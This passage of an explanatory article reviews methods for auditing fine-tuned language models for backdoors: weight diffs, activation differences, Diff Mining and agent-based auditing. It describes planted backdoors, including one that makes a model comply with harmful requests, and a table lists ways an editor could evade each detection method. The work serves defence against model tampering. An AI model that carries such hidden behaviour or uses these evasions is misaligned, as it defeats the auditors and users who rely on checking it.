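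The best tools only sampled the model's text. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some of the easier targets, but with the models trained most strongly against confessing, they were on average worse than using no tool. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

The agent often failed to use evidence it had. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask for continuations of raw text without a helper model, it never did. In other runs it followed false leads, because the honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, and stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates likely understate how well today's best auditors would do.

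The agent also had no original model to compare with, and a comparison can greatly narrow the search. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated text. An AI agent that could see this shift identified the subject much more accurately than one that could only question the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) similarly compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token. It doesn't need the weights, so it could also work on a compressed copy.

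Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared such methods on Qwen3.5-4B, a larger relative of the model that Astra edited. They planted five backdoors, including one that made the model bring up whales in otherwise normal answers and another that made it comply with harmful requests.

Their best method starts with the weight diff of the matrices that add to the residual stream, including the kind Astra edited. It takes the four strongest directions in each matrix's diff and estimates which tokens a push along each direction would make more likely in the model's final output. For the whale backdoor, "whale" should rank near the top of these tokens. In 11 of 12 tests, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the top ten.

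The researchers knew which word to look for, so that result is not a detection rate. An auditor would have to notice the word among 16 lists of words for every layer. The method might also help less with an edit like Astra's, since repetition is not tied to any particular word.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also show how an editor could avoid detection:

| Method | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Weight diffs | Reordering the neurons, or training only the matrices that read from the residual stream |
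| Activation differences and Diff Mining | Training the model to behave like the original whenever the trigger is absent |

No single method worked against both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use several. An editor who combined both kinds of evasion might still escape detection.

A diff can also raise false alarms. Another method developed by Petrowitsch and colleagues searches for the trigger and often ranked the right one first or second. But it ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model that had no backdoor and was trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A diff shows what a model has learned to detect, but the auditor still has to test whether the model does anything bad in response.

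Other methods also use diffs. *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, monitors a model in use and flags any input that strongly activates the main directions of its diff. On some backdoored models, this caught up to 100% of the requests that contained a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. For a service with a million requests a day, even a 0.5% rate would mean 5,000 false alarms. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed, and this has worked in two small demonstrations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* gives preliminary evidence that known directions in the weights, such as one for sycophancy, can reveal a bad trait during training before anyone has found a prompt that triggers it. This might succeed where Astra failed with Gemma, because the auditor would already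 know which direction to look for.

### Can AI auditors keep up with AI editors?

An auditor who has the original weights can detect an edit with a checksum, however skilled the editor is. The editor has the advantage when the auditor tries to work out what the edit does, because the editor chooses one behaviour to hide and can test the result against every published auditing tool before releasing it, while the auditor has to consider everything the model might do. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors can be made undetectable in principle.

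Astra repaired Qwen but could not spot sycophancy in the weights of a Gemma model less than a third of Qwen's size. The comparison is unfair to Astra as an auditor, because it had 50 passes to test its repair and could not run the Gemma models at all in the failed attempts. It does show how much an auditor gains from being able to run the model.

None of these studies set an AI editor against an AI auditor, so any forecast is partly a guess. Auditors will probably be able to detect simple edits as long as they have the original model and can run both versions. They are likely to miss more when there is no clean original, or when an editor has trained the model to evade their tools. More capable AI may not change this much, since it would help both editors and auditors.

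Auditing matters more now that many American companies build products on downloadable models, often Chinese ones. One person may have fine-tuned a company's copy and another may have compressed it, and either could have added a backdoor. Checksums, signatures and diffs are an easy way to deal with this risk, as long as the company keeps the original and a record of every later change.

Checksums and diffs can't help a company that distrusts the original developer. Alibaba also publishes the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, from before its final training, but a diff between the two models wouldn't reveal anything Alibaba had planted in both. A company that doesn't trust Alibaba would have to search for hidden behaviour without a trusted starting point, which the *AuditBench* agent did with limited success. Buying access to a closed model doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI's customers can't compute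 a checksum for GPT-6 Astra, so they have no direct way to confirm that they are using the same model as the day before.
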